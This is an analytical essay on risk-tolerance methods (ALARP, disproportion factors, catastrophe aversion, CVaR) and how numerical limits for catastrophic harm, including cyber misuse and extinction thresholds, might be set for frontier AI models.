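It is harder to decide which zone B is in. In the first section's example, each person's risk from B was one in 100 million a year, far inside the broadly acceptable zone. The withdrawn guidance assumes that an operator in that zone who follows good practice need not buy anything more, which amounts to a disproportion factor of zero. But B's accidents are ten times as frequent as the British criterion line allows, and would still be five times as frequent after the safeguard, so by that line B is intolerable and the cost of reducing its risk hardly matters.

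Under HSE's major-hazards policy, inspectors should consider individual and societal risk separately and require a safeguard if either justifies it, so B's operator would have to buy this one. Under the policy described in the withdrawn guidance, HSE did not enforce reductions in purely societal risk and only encouraged operators to adopt cheap measures. For a system that spreads a small risk over millions of people, as a widely used AI model might, the choice between these policies matters more than the choice between factors of 3 and 10.

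### Rare disasters and the factor

A constant factor multiplies the expected benefit, so it makes an operator spend more on every safeguard without favouring those that prevent large accidents. Halving the accident probability of A, B or C prevents 0.5 expected deaths over ten years, although an accident kills 1 person with A, 100 with B and 100,000 with C. The factor favours C only if it rises with the number of deaths in an accident, for example by equalling that number to the power 0.2. The table shows the most that each operator would have to pay for the safeguard.

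| System | Constant factor of 3 | Constant factor of 10 | Factor rising with deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £3 million | £10 million | £1 million |
| B | £3 million | £10 million | £2.5 million |
| C | £3 million | £10 million | £10 million |

The rising factor gives the same relative budgets as the risk-averse assessor whose badness score grows as deaths to the power 1.2, and it covers the usual British range of 1 to 10. If the score grew as the square of deaths, C would need a factor of 100,000, so the British range allows only mild aversion to large accidents.

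British factors may not rise with severity in this way. HSE wants them to increase with individual risk and with the severity of major accidents. Its major-hazards policy gives more weight to dangers such as an explosion in a built-up area, but HSE does not say how much more. Expected deaths were the preferred measure of societal risk in the withdrawn guidance, because researchers had questioned formulas that give large accidents extra weight. A, B and C have the same expected deaths, so they would all get the same factor by that measure.

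If the disproportion factor depends on the current level of risk, each safeguard lowers the risk and therefore the factor for the next one. An operator could install a cheap safeguard first, then use the lower factor to justify refusing an expensive one. HSE requires operators to compare all options, and combinations of options, against the same starting point, which prevents this as long as they consider the options together.

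ALARP cannot rank systems, whatever disproportion factor is used. Eliminating all of B's risk would prevent one expected death over ten years, so at a factor of 10 its operator never has to spend more than £20 million. B therefore meets the ALARP duty if every remaining safeguard costs more than that, though its risk may still be intolerable. If A's operator has neglected a £10,000 safeguard that would halve A's accidents, A fails the duty, even though every risk-averse assessor would prefer A to B.

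### Should the factor be above 1?

One argument for a factor above 1 is that the estimates are poor. HSE notes that the estimated frequency of an accident may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so a ratio of 2 may not differ meaningfully from 1. However, an estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low does not by itself justify spending more. The argument is stronger for heavy-tailed harms, where short records usually understate the average loss, and for models that omit scenarios. Even then, a high factor can count the same caution twice, because HSE already asks operators for "cautious best estimates" of risk.

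Another argument for a factor above 1 is that the operator imposes the risk on other people. HSE observed in 1992 that people want involuntary risks reduced to very low levels compared with the risks they choose for themselves. If so, a value based on risks that people choose may be too low for someone who lives next to a chemical plant. The operator also has a reason to exaggerate the cost of a safeguard, because it both estimates that cost and has to pay it. A factor above 1 makes it harder for the operator to avoid installing the safeguard by inflating the cost.

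Some people want a margin for caution because the operator can remove an unnecessary safeguard later but cannot undo a fatal accident. HSE describes its approach to such decisions as "inherently precautionary". But the standard value per death already weighs lives against money, so anyone adding a margin needs to explain why that value is too low or the estimate of deaths too optimistic.

Economists object that money spent on one safeguard is not available for others. In *ALARP*, Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) try to resolve the apparent conflict between ALARP and ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The UK Government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends consistent values per death prevented, so that departments do more where safety is cheap and less where the benefits do not justify the cost. The £5 million safeguard on B prevents half a death. If safer roads prevent one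 death for every £2 million spent, spending the £5 million on roads would prevent two and a half deaths.

This objection is strongest when one organisation chooses between safeguards or when taxpayers pay for them. A private company that refuses to protect its neighbours may use the savings to pay its shareholders more or charge its customers less, and will probably not spend them on roads.

Excessive precautions can also create new dangers. The British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* reports a complaint that some underground concrete on a nuclear site has to be as smooth as the floor of a room with precision equipment. Grinding it down exposes workers to silica dust, noise and vibration. HSE's policy is to subtract such added risks from a safeguard's benefit, but this only works for risks that someone has identified.

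Fingleton's examples of waste are weaker evidence against the disproportion factor itself. In one, a reactor's designers added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Fingleton says such cases happen because operators find it easier to add a safeguard than to argue with the regulator, and he wants them to use cost-benefit analysis more. An operator who had done that analysis could probably have refused the filters even at a factor of 10.

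### Applying ALARP to machine learning

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), a paper with contributors from HSE, applies the principle to a model that detects defects in X-ray images of welds. It compares three ways of checking each weld: a human inspector, the model alone, and a mixed method in which the model sends an image to the inspector if it detects either of the two most serious types of defect. The inspector is assumed to be perfect and costs £350 per image. If the three types of defect are equally common, the mixed method is cheapest once about 84.5% of the welds are sound. Below that, missed defects cost more than the method saves on inspectors.

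They then estimate the value of testing the model further. Testing has value only if it might change which method the company chooses. They estimate that testing the model on 100 images of welds with the most serious defect is worth up to £5,107. They consider the model's risk ALARP when further testing would cost more than it is worth.

That is a factor of 1, which is a weaker test than the one in *Edwards*. At a factor of 3, the company would have to pay up to about £15,300, if all the value counts as a safety benefit. The result also depends heavily on an error the model did not make in testing. The model recognised the most serious defect in all 60 test images that showed it, but the statistical method starts by treating every answer as equally likely, which leaves about a 1-in-64 chance that the model will classify such a weld as sound. With an average failure cost of about £97,500,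 this possible error adds about £1,500 per weld and makes the model more expensive than the inspector.

An engineer can estimate the losses in the weld example much more easily than those from a general-purpose AI model. A major failure of the weld costs £240,000 on average, and the distribution of its cost is not heavy-tailed.

### Frontier AI and unbounded harm

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, propose applying ALARP to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They want developers to adopt the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. They recognise that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They argue that under ALARP, a developer might still release such a model once measures to reduce the risk further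 would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

But ALARP does not solve this problem, because no finite cost can be disproportionate to the benefit of making an infinite harm less likely. A cap on deaths makes the benefit finite, but the choice of cap changed the budget a hundredfold in the first section's example. Choosing a disproportion factor of 10 instead of 3 raises the budget only about threefold.

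If the number of deaths is capped at the world's population of eight billion, a safeguard that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a billion would prevent eight expected deaths, worth £16 million at £2 million each. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to pay up to £160 million for it. If the safeguard lowered the chance by one in a million, the limit would be £160 billion. No existing test can tell these two safeguards apart. The cap may also be too low, since ONR expects nuclear operators to protect future generations as effectively as the present one, and nobody has agreed on how many future people to count for AI.

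For a developer, the main cost of a safeguard may be the profit lost to delay. Suppose postponing a release to make a model safer would cost £1 billion. At a disproportion factor of 10, the law would require the delay only if it prevented at least 50 expected deaths. For an accident that would kill a million people, the delay would have to lower the probability by at least one in 20,000, or about one in 6,000 at a factor of 3. Developer and regulator could easily disagree about whether a delay would achieve such a small reduction, and neither could prove the other wrong.

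Most British operators avoid such calculations by following good practice, but that is less help with frontier AI. ONR treats good practice as only a starting point for novel technology, and Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI still lacks the established standards that other industries have. A regulator could still ask a developer ONR's two basic questions: what more could it do to reduce the risk, and why hasn't it done so? The answers would reveal a cheap safeguard that the developer had ignored, without anyone having to estimate the chance of extinction.

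HSE's major-hazards policy has a precautionary rule for expensive safeguards. It applies when there is good reason to think that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, and the science is too uncertain for cost-benefit analysis to rule out a safeguard with confidence. A plausible account of how the harm could happen is enough. Catastrophic AI risks seem to meet both conditions, so a developer under this policy could not reject a safeguard just because its own estimate of the benefit was small. However, the same reasoning applies to nearly every safeguard, including not releasing the model at all, and the rule sets no limit on how many safeguards a regulator should require.

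## Whether large losses deserve extra weight

After a train accident at Kaprun killed 155 people, Austria held two days of national mourning. In 2010, 552 people died on Austrian roads, and this was seen as good news because road deaths had been falling for years. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson uses this contrast to ask whether 155 deaths in one accident are worse than 155 deaths spread over a hundred accidents. A regulator who draws a criterion line with a slope of −2, or who raises the disproportion factor with the death toll, assumes that deaths in a single accident are worse.

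Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as preferring the less spread-out of two loss distributions with the same expected number of deaths, such as A's over B's. They call the opposite preference catastrophe acceptance.

Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, separates two things that people may dislike about disasters: a large number of deaths, and a shared fate, where a single event determines whether everyone lives or dies. By an estimate she cites, asbestos would kill up to 67,000 American workers a year, but each would fall ill separately. An AI system that misread scans in a thousand hospitals after one faulty update would be a similar case, and its assessor would have to decide whether to treat the deaths as one loss.

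### The case for counting every death equally

Someone who dies in a large accident loses as much as someone who dies alone. Lichtenstein and colleagues, whom Linnerooth-Buyer quotes, think public decision-makers have a moral duty to save as many lives as possible, which implies risk neutrality. Giving large accidents extra weight conflicts with that duty when money is short. For example, a regulator that raises the number of deaths in each accident to the power 1.2 might be able to afford to prevent either one accident with 100 deaths or 250 accidents with one death each. The large accident would count as 251 and the small ones as 250 in total, so the regulator would prevent the large one, and 150 more people would die than if it had prevented the others.

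The people at risk may also object. In an earlier variant of the example, A's accident risk was 11% instead of 10%, and the assessor with the power of 1.2 still preferred A to B. If ten million people share the risk equally, the assessor has chosen the system that makes each of them about 10% more likely to die.

Linnerooth-Buyer points out that this objection assumes people care only about their own odds of survival. They may also care about how they die or what becomes of their town. Thoma (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, argues that health agencies should not impose risk neutrality on patients. A healthy 80-year-old who prefers 45 more good months for certain to a 50% chance of 100 is not irrational. But this argument is about respecting people's caution with their own lives, and it gives no reason to choose between A, B and C because each person's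 prospects are the same under all three.

### What a large accident destroys besides lives

Stefánsson imagines a remote village whose only doctors are Ann and Bob. Under one policy, exactly one of them will die. Under the other, a coin toss decides whether both die or neither does. The expected number of doctors who die is one either way, but the second policy could leave the village without a doctor. That is a good reason to avoid it, and an assessor can account for this by counting the patients who would die for lack of a doctor, without giving the doctors' own deaths extra weight because they might happen together.

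The same goes for damage to institutions. Rheinberger and Treich note that a large enough disaster can destroy the institutions that would otherwise deal with it. For example, the courts would probably not be operating after a big asteroid strike. Suppose C's accident kills 100,000 people directly and another 50,000 by overwhelming the hospitals. Its expected harm is then 0.15 deaths a year instead of 0.1, and a risk-neutral assessor ranks it last.

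Large accidents also give operators less opportunity to learn before many people have died. The earlier comparisons assumed that accident rates stay constant, but an operator would probably repair or withdraw a system after its first fatal accident. If no system has a second accident, the expected toll over ten years is 0.65 deaths for A and almost exactly 1 for both B and C. Over a century it is 1 for A, about 9.5 for B and 10 for C. An assessor who compares expected harm over more than one year and accounts for repairs can therefore favour the system with small accidents without giving large losses extra weight.

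Irreversible losses are harder to count. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich discuss, compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths. He argues that 200 million deaths, about two-thirds of the US population, would harm society far more than a million times as much as 200. Much of the additional harm presumably comes from losing a functioning country, which should be counted as part of the loss itself.

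The judge Richard Posner valued the loss from human extinction at $336 quadrillion by multiplying 12 billion people by $28 million each. He chose a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction, when the US Environmental Protection Agency was using about $8 million. An assessor who thinks the real omission is future generations should add them to the loss, which could raise the total far more than Posner's adjustment did. Also raising the value per life to account for future generations would count them twice.

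Counting consequences beyond the deaths themselves, such as grief, does not always make large accidents look worse. The economist Thomas Schelling described a family of four who must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective. Each person's chance of survival is the same whether they fly together or separately, but flying together leaves almost no chance that some will survive to mourn the others. The US President and Vice President, by contrast, travel separately so that one crash cannot kill both.

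Once the assessor has counted all these effects, the only remaining argument for extra weight is that deaths are worse when they happen together, which rests on little besides intuition. A stronger reason to raise the death toll to a power is practical, because doing so can stand in for indirect harm that nobody has managed to estimate. Anyone who uses it this way is making a factual claim about the size of that harm. With an exponent of 1.2, an accident that kills 100 people does further harm equivalent to 151 deaths, and one that kills 100,000 does further harm equivalent to 900,000. Historians of disasters could say whether those figures are plausible.

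Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, doubt that any function of the death toll can measure an accident's effect on society, because that effect depends partly on what the accident signals about future trouble. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor killed nobody at the time, so any positive power of its immediate death toll is zero, but it had large effects on the nuclear industry. Similarly, a single death that exposed a fault in an AI model used by thousands of firms could matter more than a bigger accident whose cause was unlikely to recur.

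This is a strong objection to using the death toll alone, though the signal is not a harm. People learn from it that the expected harm was higher than they thought, and acting on it may save lives. But the harmful effects of the reaction, such as closed plants and delayed treatments, should count as part of the loss.

### Fairness against catastrophe avoidance

Aversion to catastrophe can also conflict with fairness. Suppose one policy will certainly kill Ann and spare Bob, and another gives each of them an independent 50% risk of death. The second is fairer, but it has a one-in-four chance of killing both. Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that any utility function over the number of deaths that favours spreading risk equally must also favour an uncertain number of deaths over a certain number with the same expected value. This is the reverse of catastrophe aversion.

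Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) point out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that Keeney's result assumes people's risks are independent. In an example based on theirs, Ann has a 50% risk of death and Bob an independent 25% risk, so the chance that both die is 12.5%. A regulator then evens out the risks at 37.5% each. If the risks are still independent, the chance that both die rises to about 14%. If Ann and Bob now always share a fate, it rises to 37.5%. If they can never die together, it falls to zero, and in that case the new policy is both fairer and less catastrophic.

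A single AI model that everyone uses may spread risk evenly while making people more likely to be harmed together, which would make the conflict worse than in Keeney's case. But a regulator does not have to resolve that conflict within one score. The number of deaths does not show who was at risk, so a separate limit on each person's risk protects fairness more directly. This limit would not affect the choice between A, B and C, which expose everyone equally.

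### What people choose in experiments

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated in 1975 that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones. Merz, Elmer and Thieken made a similar claim about floods. Most experiments show the opposite preference, called catastrophe acceptance. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed.

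Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in a technical note also titled *Equity and Public Risk*, tested a version of Keeney's choice on 118 people. Participants chose whether society should sacrifice one unidentified person out of 100 or expose all 100 to independent risks of 1 in 100. A hundred of the 118 preferred the sacrifice, which is the catastrophe-averse answer. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 people chose to expose all 100 to the risk.

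Keller and Sarin also asked people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave each islander with a 10% risk of death. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the southerners with a 15% risk. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. That counts as catastrophe acceptance, because equal doses make the death toll slightly more variable. But the expected toll is 10 either way, and the standard deviation is 3.0 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with the other option, so the participants were almost certainly responding to fairness.

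Other experiments are less open to that explanation. Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths on the London Underground would be worse in a single accident or in separate ones. Of these, 67% said separate accidents and 20% said a single one. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether to reduce accidents with one death or accidents with 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

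In a road safety survey, Rheinberger estimated that people weighed each accident by its number of deaths raised to the power of 0.84. Extrapolated to an accident with 100 deaths, this weighting would count it as about 48 single-death accidents. A regulator who used it would also accept more expected deaths, in this case by giving less weight to each death in a large accident.

The answers also depend on wording. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme leads to 400 deaths for certain, and the other has a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths and a one-third chance of none. When the description gave the number who would die, 22% of people chose the certain result, compared with 72% when it gave the number saved. Druckman gave both numbers, and 43% chose the certain result.

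Two of the three results that show aversion involve people or dangers that may be closer to those in AI regulation. Hubert and colleagues found strong aversion among 22 senior French administrators, although these administrators were responsible for local safety. Itaoka and colleagues found it when they asked about nuclear accidents, which are rare and which individuals can do little to control. None of the listed experiments asked about an AI disaster, though one might seem more like a nuclear accident than a car crash.

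All these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 lives. Rheinberger and Treich conclude that it is unclear whether people are averse to catastrophes, or should be. They suggest that people may become numb to large numbers and be moved less by the thousandth death than by the first. If so, the participants' answers are a poor reason to care less about large accidents. But the experiments do remove the argument that large losses deserve extra weight because the public demands it.

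### Weighting losses or weighting probabilities

An assessor who still wants to give large losses extra weight can do so in two ways. One is convex disutility, which scores a loss of x as x^k, where k is greater than 1. Evans and Verlander prefer this kind of rule to criterion lines. The regulator chooses k and a maximum expected disutility, and a system fails if its expected disutility exceeds that maximum.

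The other way to give large losses extra weight is rank-dependent weighting, which leaves the losses unchanged and adjusts their probabilities. The score is the area under w(P(L > x)) instead of P(L > x), where w raises small probabilities. CVaR is an example, with w(p) equal to p/(1 − α) or 1, whichever is smaller. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a broader theory of this type that lets each person choose their own weighting, within limits. A simple example is w(p) = 2p − p², which nearly doubles small probabilities. Using w(p) = √p raises them far more.

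| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Deaths to the power 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 95% CVaR | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rank-dependent, w(p) = 2p − p² | 0.19 | 0.1999 | 0.2000 |
| Rank-dependent, w(p) = √p | 0.32 | 3.2 | 100 |

Like 95% CVaR, the weighting 2p − p² multiplies probabilities of one in 1,000 and one in a million by nearly the same factor, so it hardly separates B from C. To treat C as much worse than B, a rank-dependent rule has to raise the smallest probabilities by the largest factors, and nobody can check those probabilities.

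### How CVaR can reverse a plan

CVaR violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if option X is better than option Y, then a 5% chance of X must be better than a 5% chance of Y, provided the other 95% is the same in both cases.

Suppose an AI system has a 5% chance of failing this year. If it fails, the operator can switch it off or try to repair it while it runs. Switching it off costs $20 million for certain, while trying to repair it carries a 10% chance of losing $100 million and a 90% chance of losing nothing. If the system doesn't fail, there is no loss.

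| | Expected loss | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Before a failure: plan to switch off | $1 million | $20 million |
| Before a failure: plan to repair | $0.5 million | $10 million |
| After a failure: switch off | $20 million | $20 million |
| After a failure: repair | $10 million | $100 million |

An operator who minimises CVaR plans to attempt the repair if the system fails, but switches the system off when it does fail. Before the failure, a $100 million loss has a probability of 0.5%, so it makes up only a tenth of the worst 5% of outcomes. After the failure, its probability is 10%, so it makes up all of the worst 5%.

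An operator who foresees the reversal would pay up to $10 million this year for a contract that forces it to attempt the repair, because the contract lowers its CVaR from $20 million to $10 million. The contract saves only $0.5 million on average.

Convex disutility cannot reverse a plan in this way. With a power of 1.2, repair is better before and after the failure, and with a power of 2, switching off is better both times. The 5% chance of failure multiplies both options' scores by the same factor, so it cannot change their order.

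Buchak argues that rational people may care not only about how much they value each outcome but also about the whole shape of a gamble, including how bad its worst outcomes are. Someone can think every death equally bad and still want to be cautious when gambling with lives. Convex disutility misdescribes this person, since it makes the hundredth death in an accident worse than the first. On Buchak's view, independence is too strict because adding the same 95% chance of no loss to both options changes how likely each gamble is to end badly.

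Critics answer that people who reject independence may pay to bind themselves or to avoid free information, as the operator would pay for the contract. A defender of rank-dependent weighting can reply that the operator should stick to the original plan, since it has learned nothing unexpected. But the operator would then have to choose an action with a CVaR of $100 million over one with a CVaR of $20 million because of the 95% of cases that can no longer happen.

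Critics also point out that caution does not require giving up the independence axiom. As Thoma explains, the axioms of expected utility theory do not require people to be neutral about risks to their health, and a convex disutility function satisfies these axioms. Thoma also cites evidence that rank-dependent models fit people's choices better, but this does not show that regulators should copy those choices.

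For grading AI systems, the critics seem to have the better case. A regulator will recompute a grade after incidents and new tests. If the rule changes the preferred response merely because a foreseen failure has happened, emergency plans are hard to write. This problem matters less for a bank that uses CVaR only to decide how much capital to hold tomorrow.

### Stronger aversion needs a lighter tail

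Convex disutility has its own weakness, which is that it needs a lighter tail than expected harm does. For a Pareto distribution with a minimum loss of 1 and tail index a, the expected value of L to the power k is the area under kxᵏ⁻¹ × P(L > x). If a is greater than k, the same steps that gave the mean in the first section give

E[Lᵏ] = 1 + k/(a − k) = a/(a − k).

If a is equal to k or smaller, the area has no limit and the expected disutility is infinite.

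| Tail index a | Expected harm (k = 1) | k = 1.2 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | Infinite |
| 1.5 | 3 | 5 | Infinite |
| 1.1 | 11 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 1 or less | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

The defensible range was 0.6 to 1.3 for cyber losses and 0.4 to 1.7 for natural epidemics. For cyber losses, even the mild power of 1.2 gives a finite score only at the very top of the range. A power of 2 gives an infinite score across both ranges. This rule is therefore least able to compare the losses that most worry a catastrophe-averse assessor.

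Rank-dependent rules can have the same problem. With square-root weighting, the area is finite only if the tail index a is greater than 2, because the square root of 1/xᵃ falls as x to the power −a/2. CVaR and the weighting 2p − p² multiply small probabilities by at most a fixed factor, so, like expected harm, they are finite if a is greater than 1.

A cap on losses makes every score finite, but the score depends more on the cap when the assessor is more risk-averse. If the tail index is 0.7 and losses above the cap are counted as equal to it, raising the cap from 10,000 deaths to a million multiplies expected harm by about 4, expected disutility with a power of 1.2 by about 10, and expected disutility with a power of 2 by about 400.

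## Numerical risk limits proposed for AI

A regulator must decide how much risk is too much, however it weighs large losses. Most of the debate over numerical limits for AI goes back to Koessler and colleagues, who observed in 2024 that developers did not appear to have clear limits on the probability and severity of harm they would accept.

They call such a limit a risk threshold and compare it with two substitutes that are easier to measure. A compute threshold is based on how much computation went into training a model, and a capability threshold on what the model can do in tests. One of their example risk thresholds caps how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. This limits one point on an exceedance curve, but they also allow for limits on several points at once or on expected harm.

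Because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, they recommend using risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack with 50 or more deaths, and analysts estimate that any model able to pass a certain biology test would add a 1-in-2,000 chance. A developer whose model passes the test would then have to adopt safeguards that cut the risk at least fivefold.

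Setting the risk limit in advance stops a company from deciding what is acceptable after it has seen the estimate, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each stage of an attack, which should make the total harder to manipulate.

### Expected harm from cyber misuse

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues tried to put the companies' different thresholds on a common scale, with expected harm as the basic quantity. For each type of attack j, they compute

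E[Hⱼ] = Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ,

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is this product with AI minus the same product without it, added up over all types of attack. They then multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model, which is 1 for public access over the internet.

The formula's calibration starts with an estimated $500 billion a year of cybercrime damage, divided among ten types of attack. It then estimates how much damage a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add. For phishing, the calibration assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20% more with the model. It also assumes that 12% of the additional attempts succeed and that each success causes a $10,000 loss, which adds $19.2 billion a year. The added damage across all ten types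 is $67.9 billion a year.

| Who can use the model | Expected added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the model free to download and modify | $135.8 billion |
| The public, over the internet | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with a reference level of $1 billion, which they take from state law. To get below that level, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access.

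Apart from the $500 billion, nearly all the inputs are illustrative guesses, and the figure for vetted customers depends on release factors that nobody has measured. The total includes only harm from extra attempts. If existing attackers reached the same success rates as the new ones, it would rise by another $96.5 billion, based on the model's own numbers. The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of AI. If defence offset three quarters of the added harm from low-skill and mid-level attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. None of these changes would alter the conclusion about public access, because the estimated harm is so far above the reference level.

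The $67.9 billion total is a poor measure of disaster risk, though. About 73% of it comes from common crimes such as phishing, business email fraud and ransomware against small firms. The two most damaging types of attack, which cost $3 billion and $10 billion per successful attack, together add less than $10 million a year.

The formula also uses a single average for the harm from each type of attack. If every attack cost exactly the average for its type, the model would add an attack costing more than $1 billion about once in 380 years. But costs vary within a type. The model would add 4,500 attacks a year on large companies, at an average cost of $4 million each. If those costs followed a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.3, the top of the defensible range for cyber losses, one of these attacks would exceed $1 billion about every two years, yet expected harm would be the same.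 If the index were 1 or less and costs had no cap, the average would be infinite and the formula would give no usable answer.

Anterola and colleagues ultimately propose a limit based on capability. A model would need stronger safeguards once it can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. Anterola and colleagues argue that this threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed, so expected harm is a reason for having the limit but does not determine where it is set.

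The statistical rule behind the trigger does not prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, as it was meant to. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the chosen type of interval, a single success always meets that requirement. The trigger can also miss a model that sometimes succeeds, since a model with a 5% success rate has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts.

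### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological attacks but assign no values to the number of attempts or the deaths per success. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Experts can estimate these figures, but there are no records to check them against, whereas breach reports and police records can be used to correct a bad estimate for cybercrime.

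Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and no standard test covers all six. Models already score near the maximum on questions about planning, but their measured help with the whole process is smaller and inconsistent. In Anthropic's trials, participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as those without it. The ratio was 1.97 for Opus 4.5, but Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful.

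For a future limit, they suggest a trigger such as a doubling of the chance that an attack succeeds, with the increase concentrated in the practical stages. A relative limit does not cap expected harm. If each of the six stages had a 10% chance of success, one attack in a million would succeed. Help that made two stages certain to succeed would raise that a hundredfold, to one in 10,000. Expected harm would then be 0.001 deaths a year with one attempt every ten years and 100 deaths per success, but 1,000 deaths a year with ten attempts a year and a million deaths per success.

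### A severity without a frequency

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of advanced AI to deal with catastrophic risks. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws define these as risks of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In California, the harm must come from a single incident.

Neither definition includes a tolerable frequency, so the laws set only the severity part of an F-N limit. That severity is close to the British anchor point, which allows an accident with 50 or more deaths at most once in 5,000 years, although the American laws count serious injuries as well as deaths. A British regulator can use the anchor point to determine that a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 exceeds the limit and one of 1 in a million does not, but the American definitions include no frequency for making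 that distinction.

SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its own safety framework, not for exceeding a common limit, so the companies would have to supply the missing frequency. The thresholds that Anterola and colleagues collected, which run up to April 2026, do not include one. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is close to a limit on expected harm but gives no figure. OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026, and its biology thresholds also describe the kind of help a model can give.

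*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it assessed a score below 25% for defining risk tolerances that outsiders can verify. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) points out that a company that states no limit still has one in practice, because its choice of safeguards determines how much risk it accepts. The paper recommends that companies eventually express their tolerance as probability times severity. A limit on that product, like a criterion line of slope −1, would give large accidents no extra weight.

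According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to set acceptance criteria with a safety margin that allows for testing errors, later gains in capability and failed safeguards. Developers may express a risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. One of the code's examples pairs a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, but it uses letters as placeholders, so each developer has to choose its own numbers.

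### Extending F-N lines to extinction

A regulator could borrow the missing frequency from an older industry. For an accident with 50 deaths, it could use the British figure. Choosing a frequency for larger accidents is harder because existing limits vary widely by industry and country. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the tolerable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

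Lines of slope −1 and −2 through the British point move further apart as the number of deaths rises. They differ by a factor of 20 at 1,000 deaths and by a factor of 160 million at eight billion.

| Limit on human extinction | Highest allowed yearly chance | Expected deaths a year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Slope −1 through the British point | 1.3 in a trillion | 0.01 |
| Slope −2 through the British point | 8 in 10²¹ | 6 in 100 billion |
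| Stuart Russell's stricter figure | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| Stuart Russell's looser figure | 1 in 100 million | 80 |

The British line was not designed to cover extinction, since no chemical plant could cause it. On the extended line, extinction also counts as barely worse than an accident that kills all but a few thousand people.

In pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, proposed a limit for the risk of extinction itself. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the risk people would accept as reasonable is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He compared this with the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers.

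Russell derived a limit differently in an interview from the same month, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI* (Whitworth, 2025). He said that if one nuclear meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, the limit for extinction has to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year.

Russell's limit is less strict than it sounds. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill eight million times as many, yet the limit requires extinction to be only 10 to 100 times rarer. A line through the two points has a slope between about −0.15 and −0.3, so each death in the larger disaster counts for far less than a death in the smaller one. His limit is 800 to 8,000 times looser than the British line, which has a slope of −1.

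Extinction kills everyone, so each person's risk from it equals the chance of extinction. For an individual, Russell's looser figure looks stricter because it is a hundredth of the one-in-a-million risk that HSE calls broadly acceptable. Individual limits work for a chemical plant because few people live near it, but a regulator who applied only HSE's individual limit to extinction would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year.

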